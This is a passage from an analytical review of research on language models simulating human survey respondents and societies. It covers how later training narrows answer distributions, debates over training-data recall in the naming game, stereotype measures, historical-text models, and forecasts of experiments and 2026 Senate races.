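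Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored highest of the 45 models, at 40.8. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 followed with about 34.5, and ten models scored below 0. These models date from 2025 or earlier. Within model families, larger models generally did better, so newer ones may well score higher. More reasoning before answering made little difference. Claude's score fell slightly, to 39.5, when it could reason first.

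The averages combine datasets with very different scores. Claude scored 67 on a US opinion survey but only 5.5 on choices between gambles. It scored 71 on classic trolley problems but −38 on dilemmas from the Moral Machine, a website about moral choices. Scores also fell when models predicted the responses of a particular group instead of the general population. The drop was 9.9 points for groups defined by religious practice but only 1.2 for men and women. Hu and colleagues chose questions on which groups differ a lot, so these drops are probably larger than usual.

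### Help with consensus, harm with disagreement

SimBench includes base models and assistants from the same families:

| Model | Base model's score | Assistant's score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 13.3 | 27.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.2 | 16.6 |
| OLMo-2-32B | 15.9 | 18.3 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 13.8 | 9.6 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 2.6 | −21.4 |

Later training seems to help large models and hurt small ones. Across 13 pairs of models, each pair being one model before and after later training, the effect also depended on how much people disagreed. Hu and colleagues measured disagreement by entropy, scaled so that 0 means everyone gave the same answer and 1 means an even split. Where people largely agreed, later training raised scores by up to 40 points. The benefit shrank steadily as disagreement grew, and later training lowered scores above an entropy of about 0.8, which is a split of roughly 76/24 on a question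 with two options.

Hu and colleagues then estimated how much of the effect was due to narrower answers. Narrowing subtracted 1.74 points on average, and the other changes added 6.46, for a net gain of 4.72. This suggests that developers could improve simulations by keeping the other benefits of later training while avoiding the narrowing.

Hu and colleagues questioned the two kinds of model differently. For base models, they measured the probability of completing the prompt with each option's letter. They asked assistants to state what percentage of the group would choose each option. This was reasonable, since assistants did much worse when their letter probabilities were used, in many cases scoring far below 0. But some of the apparent benefit of later training may come from being able to ask a different question. The scores are also weak evidence about the usual silicon sample, in which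 an assistant gives one answer per simulated person.

The trade-off could also arise if base models are merely vague. Suppose the average distance between an even split and people's actual answers is 0.335, as it is for SimBench's questions about whole populations. A model that answers 50/50 to everything scores −34 on a question where people split 95/5, but 70 on one where they split 60/40. An assistant that answers 95/5 to both scores 100 on the first question and −4 on the second. The graph of their difference would slope downwards, as Hu and colleagues' does, even though the 50/50 model has no information about anyone's opinions. Llama 3.1 70B's base score of 1.2 suggests that some base models are close to answering this way. Ruling out this explanation would require showing that base models also identify the more popular option on divisive questions.

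### Comparisons with the same prompt

Shapira and colleagues made a fairer comparison, testing how well 120 pairs of base models and assistants predicted 10,050 decisions by real people. The people were playing against language models, usually without being told, in games where they bargained, decided whether to trust a seller, negotiated a price, or played a repeated game such as the prisoner's dilemma. Shapira and colleagues gave each model the rules and everything that had happened so far, then recorded its probabilities for the player's next decision.

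Base models' predictions correlated better with people's decisions than assistants' predictions did in 213 of 235 comparisons. The prompt's format can't explain this result. Base models did better five times as often as assistants when both models in a pair received the same plain text, and about five times as often when both received the assistant's chat format, which base models had never been trained on.

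Assistants did better in simpler situations. They won about four times as often on games played only once and twice as often on choices between gambles, and they also did better in the first round of the longer games. Shapira and colleagues call this pattern a "normative bias", since people behave more like the theory when they have no history with an opponent. But "normative" covers two different things here. In the one-off games, the assistants' predictions were closer to game theory's solution, which in the prisoner's dilemma is to betray the other player, whereas raters who like fairness would presumably favour cooperation. We can't tell from the win counts which way the assistants erred, because the wins are based on correlation, which stays the same if a model expects everyone to be a little kinder than they are.

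*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison, covering more than 200,000 participants in hundreds of psychology experiments. It measures how much probability models gave to each participant's actual responses. Base models predicted these responses better than the assistants, reasoning models and image-reading models made from them in almost every direct comparison. The differences were small, averaging 0.11 standard deviations for assistants and 0.14 for reasoning models. In the Qwen family, however, the gap for assistants grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, even as the base models improved.

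Binz and colleagues also checked whether narrowing alone could explain the gap. If later training only made a model's most likely answer more likely, that answer would stay the same and would match people's responses as often as before. It matched them less often, so later training must also change which answer is most likely.

Unlike Shapira and colleagues, they found that assistants were at a disadvantage in every type of experiment. This may be because their prompts included the transcript of the participant's session so far. Assistants in the games study also lost their early advantage once a history had built up.

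### Which stage does the narrowing?

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, traced the narrowing through the stages of later training. They used a simple task in which the prompt states the probabilities, for example 70% for A and 30% for B, and the model has to pick one. Over 200 repetitions, a good simulator would come close to 70 and 30. These are the average distances from the stated probabilities for OLMo-2, a model whose developers have released every stage:

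| Stage | Distance |
|---|---|
| Base model | 0.236 |
| After worked examples | 0.321 |
| After training on preferred replies | 0.411 |
| After rewards for correct answers | 0.442 |

More training of the ordinary kind didn't have this effect. A version of Qwen2.5 trained on trillions of additional tokens, mostly code, had a distance of 0.168, compared with 0.203 for the base model and 0.540 for the assistant. Jang and colleagues also added different fractions of the changes that later training had made to a model's internal numbers, and found that the answers became narrower as the fraction increased.

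These results suggest that raters' taste for typical text is only part of the cause. The assistant version of Mistral 7B, which its developer describes as trained on worked examples without human ratings, had a distance of 0.45, compared with 0.20 for its base model. In Zhang and colleagues' own test, the score for how varied a model's poems were fell from 45.4 for the base model to 20.8 after training on worked examples and 10.8 after training on preferences, so more than two-thirds of the loss came before the preference stage. Worked examples don't always narrow answers, though. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that some models are too varied for the task, and that further training on suitable examples can correct either too much or too little variety.

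The same fault appears in silicon samples, where the model simulates people instead of picking A or B at stated odds. When Jang and colleagues asked the same person simulated by GPT-4o the same survey question 50 times, all 50 answers were identical in 57% of cases. This is a problem because each persona prompt gives only six demographic facts, which describe thousands of people who disagree with each other. If the prompt described one individual completely, identical answers wouldn't matter, since real people are fairly consistent too.

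Even when later training narrows the range of a model's answers, the answer that remains can come from the training text. GPT-4o chose 42 in 78% of attempts when asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100. In The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy, a well-known comic science-fiction novel, 42 is the answer to the ultimate question of life, the universe and everything.

### Asking for the distribution

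If an assistant still contains information about the whole range of answers, asking differently might bring it out. Zhang and colleagues asked for several answers at once, each with a probability. A model that told the same coffee joke all five times it was asked for one gave five different jokes when asked for five with their probabilities. After preference training, this method kept about 67% of the base model's variety in poems, compared with 24% for ordinary requests. The probabilities may not be necessary, since *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) reports that the method did no better than asking a model for all the answers it could give.

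Zhang and colleagues also simulated conversations in which one person asks another to donate part of a $2 payment to charity. With ordinary prompts, simulated donors usually agreed readily. When the model proposed several replies at each turn and the program picked one, some donors hesitated or changed their minds, and the amounts donated were closer to what real people had given. This suggests that some of the agreeableness comes from a narrowed range of replies, since a refusal can be likely without ever being the most likely reply.

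Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o directly what share of the public would choose each survey answer. On 100 Pew questions, the average distance from the real results was 0.22, compared with 0.46 for a sample of 100 simulated people. Asking directly was more accurate even on the 25 questions where its estimates were worst. But this method doesn't simulate individual people, so it can't supply the characters for an agent society. For the simulated people, Jang and colleagues varied the wording and the order of the options from one person to the next, which lowered the distance to 0.36.

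Undoing the narrowing caused by later training leaves in place what came from the training text. When Zhang and colleagues had Claude 4 Sonnet name US states and give a probability for each, the result closely matched how often each state appears in a large collection of web text. That match is a success if the aim is to recover the base model's variety, but it would be a mistake in a simulated sample of Americans, because people write about some states far more than their populations warrant.

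### Sorting the distortions

| Distortion | Likely source | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The same answer nearly every time | Later training | Controlled comparisons, mainly of small models on artificial tasks |
| Poor prediction of people in repeated games | Later training | Controlled comparison with identical prompts |
| Agreeable and socially desirable answers | Later training | Inference |
| Knowledge of named theories and famous results | Training text | Inference |
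| Exaggerated group differences | Both | Inference |

Later training plausibly makes simulated people more agreeable, but none of the comparisons above measured agreeableness separately. Hu and colleagues suggest that assistants score badly on a test of Machiavellianism, the willingness to manipulate others, because their training discourages such views. Yet the five best models did about as badly at predicting how funny people find jokes, which has no obvious connection to agreeableness. Hu and colleagues also list conspiracy beliefs among the failures, but these models score between 16 and 33 on them in the paper's own chart. The training text could contribute too, since people present themselves favourably in writing. Settling this would require checking whether base models give less agreeable answers to the same questions.

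Knowledge of Heider's theory or of the classic default experiment almost certainly comes from the training text. Recitation doesn't require later training, since GPT-4-Base recited *Star Wars* during a simulated crisis without it. Later training may still affect when a simulated person displays knowledge, as perhaps with the twins who knew how many countries Africa has.

Narrowing can either exaggerate or shrink differences between groups. Suppose that 40% of one group and 60% of another agree with a statement, and that the base model has both figures right. With the exponent of 7.3, they become 5% and 95%, and the gap grows from 20 points to 90. But if the real figures are 60% and 90%, they become 95% and almost 100%, and the gap shrinks from 30 points to 5. In both cases, later training changes the size of a difference whose direction comes from the training text. This could be why Ratto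 found that models exaggerate some differences and erase others. However, different models also distorted the same group in different directions, which narrowing alone wouldn't explain.

It could also explain an odd result in Li and colleagues' study. When the prompt gave only a person's sex, GPT-4 mostly answered that abortion should always be a personal choice. When the prompt also gave race, education and religion, its most common answer was that the law should permit abortion only in cases of rape, incest or danger to the woman's life. If a model nearly always gives the most likely answer, a few added details can switch almost the whole sample from one answer to another.

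Binz and colleagues found that adding details such as age, education and clinical diagnoses to their prompts barely improved predictions of individual behaviour. This was true of base models as well as assistants, so the weakness doesn't seem to come from later training.

### What a clean experiment would vary

Existing comparisons test later training as a whole or add its stages one after another. As Jang and colleagues acknowledge, this shows where the damage accumulates but not what each stage would do by itself. To measure that, developers would have to train separate versions of one base model on worked examples only, on ratings only, on both, and on an equal amount of further ordinary text. They should also test several kinds of ratings, including one that corrects for typicality and one that doesn't reward agreeableness.

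To separate the two effects, researchers would need to vary the training text independently of later training. They could train one base model on an ordinary collection of text and another on the same collection without, for example, articles about how Democrats and Republicans differ. Training two large models from scratch would be expensive, and small ones simulate people too poorly to be informative. It would be cheaper to train two copies of an existing base model on different additional text before any later training.

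Researchers should then give every version the same prompts, using questions that real people have also answered, and score all the versions the same way. They would record the average answer, the spread within each group and the gap between groups separately. If the articles cause the exaggerated party differences, removing them should shrink the gaps even in the base model. If narrowing causes them, later training should widen the gaps on questions where the two parties have opposite majorities and shrink them where the parties have the same majority.

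## How can one tell recall from behaviour that arises in the simulation?

Few researchers can train large models from scratch to find out where a result comes from, so most have to judge from a finished model's behaviour whether a simulated society has produced a result or repeated one from the training text. A dispute over a simple game shows how hard this is.

### The naming game

In the naming game, two players each pick a word at the same time. Both gain if the words match and lose if they don't, and then they move on to other partners. In experiments with people, a whole group can end up using the same word, although nobody organises it and each player is only trying to match their current partner.

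In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had copies of a language model play this game, usually in groups of 24. At each step a program drew two copies at random, and each picked one of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each copy's prompt listed its last five games, with both players' choices and the points. The prompt described 100 rounds between Player 1 and Player 2 and didn't mention a group.

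Every group came to use a single letter. Groups running on Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so by about the fifteenth round, while those running on Llama 2 took longer. Groups of 200 also agreed on a letter.

Groups settled on some letters more often than others, even when individual copies had no preference at the start. In a version with only Q and M, copies of Llama 3.1 with an empty memory chose M 50.8% of the time, statistically indistinguishable from an even split. Yet groups of them tended to settle on M, an effect Flint Ashery and colleagues call collective bias.

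Another test measured how firmly a group held to its letter by adding a committed minority of copies programmed to play the other letter every time. A large enough minority converted everyone else. The share of the group needed ranged from 2% in one case with Llama 3 to 67% in one with Llama 2, compared with about 25% in an experiment with people.

### Objection and reply

Barrie and Törnberg (2025) make two objections in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, one of which concerns memory. In the standard naming game, players who match on a word forget every other word they have collected, so they are more likely to match on it again. Barrie and Törnberg found this rule in the simulation's code, and they consider the resulting agreement trivial.

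Their other objection is that the models may have already learned how such games end. They gave 14 models the rules and asked each one ten times whether the setup resembled any theory in social science, what the best move was after a match, and how the game would "converge globally". Most models identified a coordination game, in which players gain by making the same choice, and answered that a player should repeat a successful choice. Many also predicted that play would settle on one option, though less reliably.

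In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli defend the memory rule as a normal part of the game. In their view, the interesting question is how pairs that have agreed on different words end up with the same one. They then asked several models whether the prompt described one opponent or a whole population, and every answer was one opponent. A model's prediction of "global" agreement therefore apparently referred to agreement between two players. If each copy had kept to the first letter that worked, different pairs would have kept different letters and the group would never have agreed.

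### What each argument establishes

The objection about memory is hard to assess because the original paper and the reply describe the simulation differently. According to the original paper, the forgetting rule belongs to a simple mathematical model used for comparison, while the language models chose from the full list every time. The reply doesn't make this distinction.

However, the copies' own habits can't explain the agreement. Early in the game with Q and M, copies of Llama 3.1 repeated their letter after a match 99.4% of the time and switched after a mismatch 97.3% of the time. If they always did both, a copy playing Q and a copy playing M would both switch after meeting, leaving one of each, and two matching copies would keep their letter. A group that started with 12 of each letter would therefore have 12 of each forever. Knowing that one should repeat a successful choice isn't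 enough for the copies to agree. They must also do something else, such as favouring the letter that has been more common over several games.

Collective bias is good evidence against simple recall, because no textbook contains the prediction that M will beat Q. But individual copies were unbiased only for their first two moves and showed a preference by the third. A copy that had played M against Q, and then Q against M, chose M next with a probability of 84.8%. With the letters swapped throughout, an unbiased copy should choose Q with the same probability, but the measured probability was 45.1%. Researchers can measure this preference in a single copy by writing the history into its prompt. The group therefore amplified a preference that individual copies already showed once they had a history. That preference may well have come from the training text in some way. The base model of Llama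 3.1 showed a similar bias, so later training is not needed to produce it.

Flint Ashery and colleagues also argue that committed minorities should have failed if the copies had been following a known strategy, because the standard advice is to stick with an established choice. This seems too strong, since a player who understands coordination games will also abandon a letter that keeps failing. The reversals show that the copies responded to events rather than following a fixed script, but they could have done so with or without knowledge of game theory. A better argument is that some groups of Llama 3.1 gave up an established letter without any minority pushing them, which a player who knew the textbook advice would have had no reason to do.

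The models' answers to Barrie and Törnberg's questions show that they have relevant knowledge, but not that they used it while playing. Barrie and Törnberg also asked specifically for a theory in social science, a request that was not in the game's prompt. Even a model with no knowledge of the literature could work out the best move after a match from the points.

In other games, models that recognise the game may be more likely to act on that recognition. Flint Ashery and colleagues concede this for the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. In their informal tests in early 2024, most models' answers gave the existing literature as the basis for their choices. Such answers are more direct evidence of recall than naming the game, although a model's explanation of its choice can be wrong.

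Barrie and Törnberg are right that agreement alone can't distinguish recall from behaviour that arises in the simulation. But details such as which letter a group settles on, and how large a minority must be to change that choice, are much harder to attribute to recall. Even if the behaviour did arise in the simulation, neither side's evidence shows that people would behave the same way. Flint Ashery and colleagues say they weren't using the models as stand-ins for people, and they suspect that collective bias is peculiar to language models.

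### Asking for the study

Asking a model to name the study is an easy way to check whether it has relevant knowledge. But a correct answer, as in the PIMMUR audit and the naming game, doesn't show that the model would use that knowledge in the simulation. The model may also have inferred the answer rather than recalled it.

One way to test for recall is to ask a model for something that nobody could work out. In *Chronologic*, Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) removed fictional or obscure names from 60 passages in 16 of the historical books they were using to test models, then asked four models to fill them in. The models got none right in 240 attempts. Underwood and colleagues also used a multiple-choice version to check whether models did better on test questions from books whose missing names they could guess, and found no relationship.

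The equivalent test for an experiment would be to describe the design and ask the model for the number of participants or the exact size of the effect. A correct answer would be strong evidence of memory, but a wrong answer would show much less, because a model can learn that people tend to keep a preselected option without remembering the figures from any study.

Recognition doesn't always make a simulation unrealistic, either. Barrie and Törnberg cite research in which economics students were more likely than others to reach the outcome that theory predicts, and they describe this as a human form of leakage. If the simulated person is an economics student, perhaps the model ought to recognise the game.

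### Disguising the setting

If a result depends on familiar wording, it should weaken when the wording changes. Flint Ashery and colleagues replaced the letters with random strings of six characters and rewrote the rules as bullet points and as a short narrative. The groups still agreed and still favoured particular strings. The result therefore probably did not depend on specific letters or phrases.

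Barrie and Törnberg reply that this kind of disguise does not hide the game's structure. They suggest inventing a new game, but point out that it would have to be of scientific interest and that researchers would need to show that people play it the same way.

Disguising a study can also make behaviour look like recall when it isn't. Ju, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *Sense and Sensitivity*, ask whether simulated agents follow their instructions as intended. If an effect disappears when a researcher turns a laboratory game into a story about two neighbours, the model may no longer recognise the study, but it may also have misunderstood the task, or the story may have changed what a sensible person would do. Researchers should therefore run the disguised version with real participants too.

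The reverse test would keep the familiar wording and change a rule. In the naming game, researchers could reward mismatches instead of matches. Copies that respond to the points would then have no reason to settle on one letter, so if they still did, they would probably be recalling the usual outcome. Passing this test would be only weak evidence that the original result did not come from recall, because a capable model will usually notice the new rule.

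### Comparing classic and new designs

Researchers can also test one effect in two experiments, a famous one and one that they have just designed. The digital twins that kept the preselected option in a classic experiment but not in a new one suggest what recall might look like. To interpret such a result, we need four numbers. These are invented, and give the treatment effect in percentage points:

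| | Classic design | New design | Classic minus new |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12 | 10 | 2 |
| Model | 30 | 1 | 29 |
| Model minus people | 18 | −9 | 27 |

The model's effect is 18 points too large in the classic design and 9 points too small in the new one. Each gap has several possible explanations. A model that exaggerates every effect might show 30 points in the classic design and 28 in the new one. It would have the same 18-point gap in the classic design, but the design's fame would not be the cause. A model that barely responds to anything might show 3 points in the classic design and 1 in the new one, which would give the same 9-point shortfall in the new design.

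The difference between the two gaps is 27 points here, but 0 for both of those other models. Subtracting one gap from the other removes any error that is the same in both designs, and any difference between the designs that affects people and models equally. The human results are needed to check whether the model's effect fell by 29 points simply because the new design was weaker. People's effect fell by only 2 points, so that explanation is unlikely.

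The subtraction works less well if a model multiplies effects instead of adding to them. A model that makes every effect 2.5 times as large would turn people's effects of 12 and 10 into 30 and 25. The gaps would be 18 and 15, and they would differ by only 3 because people responded almost equally to both designs. If people's effects had been 12 and 2, the model would have shown 30 and 5, and the gaps would have differed by 15 without any recall. Researchers should therefore choose pairs of designs that have similar effects on people.

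The difference between the gaps also combines the random error in all four results. With 500 respondents in each condition and answers near 50%, the standard error is about 3.2 points for each effect and about 6.3 points for the difference between the gaps. A difference of 27 points is still clear, but one of 8 points wouldn't be.

Even a clear difference in a single pair of experiments doesn't prove recall, since the designs differ in more than fame. With 20 pairs on different subjects, the other differences should partly cancel, while an advantage for famous designs would keep appearing. The test also can't detect a bias that affects both designs. If a model has learned from its training text that people always keep preselected options, it will exaggerate their effect in the new experiment too.

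### Using results that came later

One way to rule out recall is to test a model on results that didn't exist when its developers collected the training text. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) does this with draft survey questions. Its rationale is that a model that reproduces a published survey may be recalling the results instead of modelling people's opinions, so agreement with old data can make it look better at new questions than it is.

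The same concern applies to forecasts of experiments. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, found that GPT-4's predictions correlated at 0.85 with 476 treatment effects from 70 US survey experiments. The relevant figure for detecting recall in such a study is the accuracy for experiments that were still unpublished when the training text ended.

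That date can be hard to establish. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that the date developers report often differs from the date at which a model's knowledge ends. Developers may also add newer material in later training, and researchers may have described an experiment's results in a talk or a draft long before publication. The safest order is to run the simulation first, deposit its predictions, and only then collect answers from people.

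A new result can still be predictable, however. Suppose 43% of people supported a policy last year and 44% support it this year. A model that remembers last year's figure will appear to forecast this year's very accurately. Researchers can check for this by comparing the model with a rule that repeats the last published figure. This test doesn't rule out stereotypes or folk sociology, which can also produce an accurate forecast when the new result happens to agree with them.

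### Measuring caricature

A stereotype isn't contained in any single study, so asking a model about studies won't reveal it. In *CoMPosT*, Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023) instead measure how much a simulated person's answer is about the person's group rather than the subject at hand. In one example, GPT-4 wrote online forum comments on computers and electronics. The comments were about that subject when it played a "person", but about identity when it played a nonbinary person.

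Their first measure, individuation, is whether a classifier can distinguish the group's answers from those of an unspecified "person". They generated 100 answers of each kind, trained the classifier on 80% of them and tested it on the rest. If its accuracy is no better than the 50% expected by chance, there is no caricature to look for.

The second measure is exaggeration, since real groups also differ and a recognisable answer need not be a caricature. Cheng and colleagues had GPT-4 write as a member of the group with no subject, and as a "person" with the subject. They found the words that distinguish these two sets of texts and used them to define a scale running from the subject to the group. If s is the average position of a set of answers on this scale, the score is

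exaggeration = (s(group, subject) − s(person, subject)) ÷ (s(group, no subject) − s(person, subject))

For example, if the group's answers have a position of 0.1 and the other two sets have positions of −0.2 and 0.4, the score is 0.3 ÷ 0.6, or 0.5. The group's answers are then halfway between a normal comment on the subject and a text that is only about the group.

Across 15 kinds of person, the highest scores on the forum were for nonbinary, Black, Hispanic, Middle Eastern and conservative people. Broad subjects such as health produced more caricature than specific ones such as overcoming a fear of driving. We would expect this if the prompt serves as a clue to its source, because the group's label has more influence on what kind of text comes next when the prompt contains little else.

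A low score doesn't mean an answer is free of stereotypes. Simulated women scored low, yet one of them praised her new vacuum cleaner when GPT-4 had no set topic, and Cheng and colleagues found other gender stereotypes in the women's comments. Individuation can also be high for the wrong reason. In simulated interviews, accuracy was above 95% for every group, partly because the answers varied so little that they were easy to sort.

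More importantly, the scores don't use any writing by real people. A real conservative might also bring up politics in a comment on health, and the scores can't show whether GPT-4's conservatives do so more often than real ones. Researchers could check by collecting comments from real members of each group and calculating the same two scores for them. *Shachi* (2025), a framework for building simulated societies, has since reused the scores, but to test how well it reproduces earlier simulations rather than to compare simulated people with real ones.

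### Simulating a pandemic with text from 2019

Researchers can use a model whose training text ended before a past event, instead of waiting for new results. The best-known example is *In Silico Sociology* (Kozlowski, Kwon and Evans, 2024), a study of opinions about the COVID-19 pandemic. It used a version of GPT-3 whose training text ended in October 2019 and which had not been further trained as an assistant.

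Kozlowski and colleagues began each prompt with a speaker who was either a strong conservative and proud Trump voter or a strong liberal and proud Clinton voter. They then wrote that COVID-19 had become one of the biggest political issues, with a lot of controversy around, for example, whether masks should be compulsory. GPT-3 completed the speaker's opinion. The researchers covered 49 issues in 179 wordings and generated 500 answers for each wording and party, 179,000 in total. A program rated whether each answer was closer in meaning to phrases such as "good idea" or "bad idea".

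A prediction counted as correct if the difference between the parties had the same direction as in real surveys, and 84% of predictions were correct. On established issues such as abortion and gun control, GPT-3 got the direction right for most wordings of 35 out of 37 questions. The two counts aren't quite comparable, but accuracy seems to have been only moderately lower on new subjects.

The model can't have remembered these opinions, and the prompts didn't specify which party would hold which view. But they did describe the issues as political and controversial, which could lead the model to make the parties disagree. Guessing would also be right about half the time, since there are only two possible directions. Many of the 49 issues concern masks, vaccines or lockdowns, so they are far from independent. A general rule that conservatives object to government mandates would predict many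 of the results.

GPT-3 could have learned that rule from politicians' speeches, ordinary people's posts or political scientists. One academic theory, that conservatives put more weight on freedom and liberals on protection from harm, fits most of what happened. Other research suggested the opposite, because it associates conservatism with fear of threats and contamination, and Republicans had been more worried than Democrats about Ebola in 2014. So GPT-3 wasn't following that research on most issues, but it may have followed the theory about freedom.

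GPT-3 also got some forecasts wrong. Its simulated conservatives were more likely than its simulated liberals to favour requiring proof of vaccination on planes and in bars, and to call the virus dangerous. When asked for reasons, it was the conservatives who tended to describe the virus as a foreign weapon. Kozlowski and colleagues suggest that such errors may mark points where history could have gone differently. That is possible, but a wrong forecast looks the same whether the model has identified a course history could have taken or has simply made a mistake.

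### Models that have read only old texts

GPT-3's training data ended at a useful date by chance, but several groups now choose the date on purpose and train models only on older texts. Telling a modern model to play a Victorian isn't an adequate substitute. *TimeCapsule* (2026), which presents a model trained only on texts from 1800 to 1875, compares such role-play to "costume drama", in which characters have period manners and present-day assumptions. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) found that human readers could tell a modern model's output from authentic texts even after the model was trained further on period prose, although an automated judge could not.

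Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026, *Introducing talkie*) trained talkie, one of the largest of the new models, on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. They also trained a "modern twin" with the same design and amount of computation, but on text from the web. Any difference between the two base models should therefore come from their training text.

Underwood and colleagues tested how well talkie and its twin, among other models, represent English-language writing from 1831 to 1930. On questions with missing phrases or sentences, talkie gave the authentic answer a higher probability than the false ones 39.5% of the time, compared with 18.2% for its twin. When models wrote their own answers, however, commercial models did better than the historical ones, and no model was fully convincing.

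A model's cutoff date doesn't guarantee that its training data contains nothing newer. Levine and colleagues report that talkie learned some details about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Luo and colleagues found that their model TypewriterLM, whose training data is meant to end in 1913, had learned of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. The cause was a library record that gave a whole series of volumes the date of the first one.

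To measure leakage, Luo and colleagues asked several historical models about events from before and after their end dates:

| Model, after later training | Earlier events it could explain (%) | Later events it could explain (%) |
|---|---|---|
| talkie | 53.3 | 0.9 |
| TypewriterLM, larger training set | 20.3 | 0.6 |
| GPT-1900 | 13.5 | 0.2 |

These figures use the more lenient of two standards, which doesn't require the right year. The right-hand column is weak evidence that little has leaked, because a model that can explain only a fifth of the events it should know about will also fail to reveal most of what has leaked. Modern social values matter more than modern facts in a simulation of people, and Luo and colleagues add that the values would be harder to detect.

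Later training can also introduce modern influences. Levine and colleagues taught talkie to converse with the help of etiquette manuals and cookbooks, but they also had Claude rate its replies, and after this training an earlier version wrote in the numbered lists of the modern web. For TypewriterLM, Luo and colleagues limited the answers to words from an old source text and a short list of common words, though a modern model wrote the first set of questions.

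An end date for the training texts also doesn't place a model in a particular year. Res Obscura's *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?* reports that talkie sometimes names Herbert Hoover as the current president and sometimes James Buchanan, with Lincoln expected to succeed him. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) warns against treating such a model as a person drawn from a past population, because the surviving texts are a poor record of everyday speech and of marginalised people. Hardly any opinion surveys exist from before 1931 to check the model's answers against.

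These models are more promising for studying recall than for simulating people of our great-grandparents' time. Barrie and Törnberg doubt that anyone can solve the leakage problem without strict control over the training text, and talkie and its twin provide much of that control. Heider's theory of social balance dates from 1946, so it should be absent from talkie's training text, but it presumably appears many times in its twin's. Researchers could run the social-balance simulation on both base models, with examples in the prompt to show the answer format.

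If only the twin's groups became balanced, Heider's theory would be a likely source, although the web differs from old books in many other ways. If talkie's groups became balanced too, talkie couldn't have learned this from Heider, but it could have learned it from the much older saying that the enemy of my enemy is my friend.

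## When can a simulation be used to estimate what a real society would do?

A simulation that doesn't rely on recall can still be wrong about people, so researchers have to check its accuracy against results from real people. Models have done well in some of these comparisons, such as predicting which messages change opinions most, but poorly in others, especially where the outcome depends on people responding to each other.

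### Predicting experiments

The best result so far comes from Hewitt and colleagues, who collected 70 survey experiments with 105,165 American participants in total. The effects GPT-4 predicted had a correlation of 0.85 with the real treatment effects. In a typical experiment, some participants read a message, others don't, and everyone then answers the same questions. The researchers gave GPT-4 a description of a hypothetical American and a question, with or without the message, and had it estimate that person's answer. The predicted effect was the difference between the average answers with and without the message.

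GPT-4 predicted study results at least as well as human forecasters did. It doesn't seem to have relied on recall, because its accuracy was just as high for studies published after its training (Miller 2025, *Social Science Moves In Silico*).

A high correlation means that GPT-4 usually got the direction and relative size of effects right, but not necessarily their absolute size. In a commentary on the version of the study published in *Nature* in 2026, the economist Steve Bickley notes that the effects GPT-4 predicted were about twice as large as the real ones. Researchers could halve the predictions, but only for experiments similar to those in the archive, because other kinds might need a different correction.

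The figure of 0.85 also combines predicting differences between topics with predicting differences between messages on the same topic. Some opinions are easier to change than others, so a model can achieve a good correlation across 70 experiments partly by predicting which topics those are. Someone choosing between ten messages on one topic needs to predict how the effects of those ten differ. Megastudies, which test many treatments on the same outcome, are closer to that task. The *Nature* version included 15 of them, and the correlations were lower, though still comparable to those of pooled experts.

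GPT-4 predicted how people's answers change immediately after they read something alone. The experiments didn't test whether those people held the same opinion a month later, argued about it with their relatives or acted on it. Effects that depend on circumstances are also harder to simulate. *Can AI Replace Human Subjects?* (2024), an early report on the project by Cui, Li and Zhou, found that GPT-4 reproduced 76% of the main effects in 154 experiments. According to *The AI interviewer*, GPT-4 reproduced only 47% of the interactions, in which one change alters the effect of another, as when a message persuades people only if a doctor delivers it.

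Field experiments, which measure what people do in ordinary life, are a harder test than surveys. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) studied 276 of them, and *The AI interviewer* puts the models' accuracy at about 78%. But newer models are harder to test on published studies because, as Luke Hewitt told Miller, their training text includes more recent studies and some models can search the web.

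*Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) avoided this problem by using studies whose plans were public but whose results came out only in 2026, after the models' training text ended. Models read the plans and forecast 889 treatment effects from 39 papers. The best model's median error was 0.054 standard deviations, and its forecasts were substantially better than always guessing zero or the average effect of the other papers. The average squared error was 0.0218. Its square root, 0.148, is well above the median error, so a minority of forecasts must have been far off.

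These models forecast each effect directly, without playing anyone, and they had the help of plans in which researchers often state what they expect to find. Vivalt's result is therefore strong evidence that models have learned something about how people respond, but it is no evidence that simulating those people is the best way to use that knowledge.

### Two simulated polls of the 2026 midterms

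Elections are a good test of simulated polls because nobody knows the result in advance. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* covers 14 competitive races. For each state, the firm drew 1,000 simulated voters from a detailed table of the population, which it had adjusted to match the 2024 election results and Pew's 2026 figures for party identification. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol then estimated how likely each one was to vote for each candidate. Verasight fixed its forecasts five weeks before the election and compared them with polling averages from the same day:

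| | Simulated voters | Polling averages |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error in the margin (points) | 8.3 | 6.4 |
| Average lean towards Republicans (points) | 5.7 | 3.8 |
| Typical error after removing that lean (points) | 6.0 | 5.1 |
| Winners called correctly, out of 14 | 9 | 10 |

The third row follows from the first two:

(typical error)² = (lean)² + (remaining error)²

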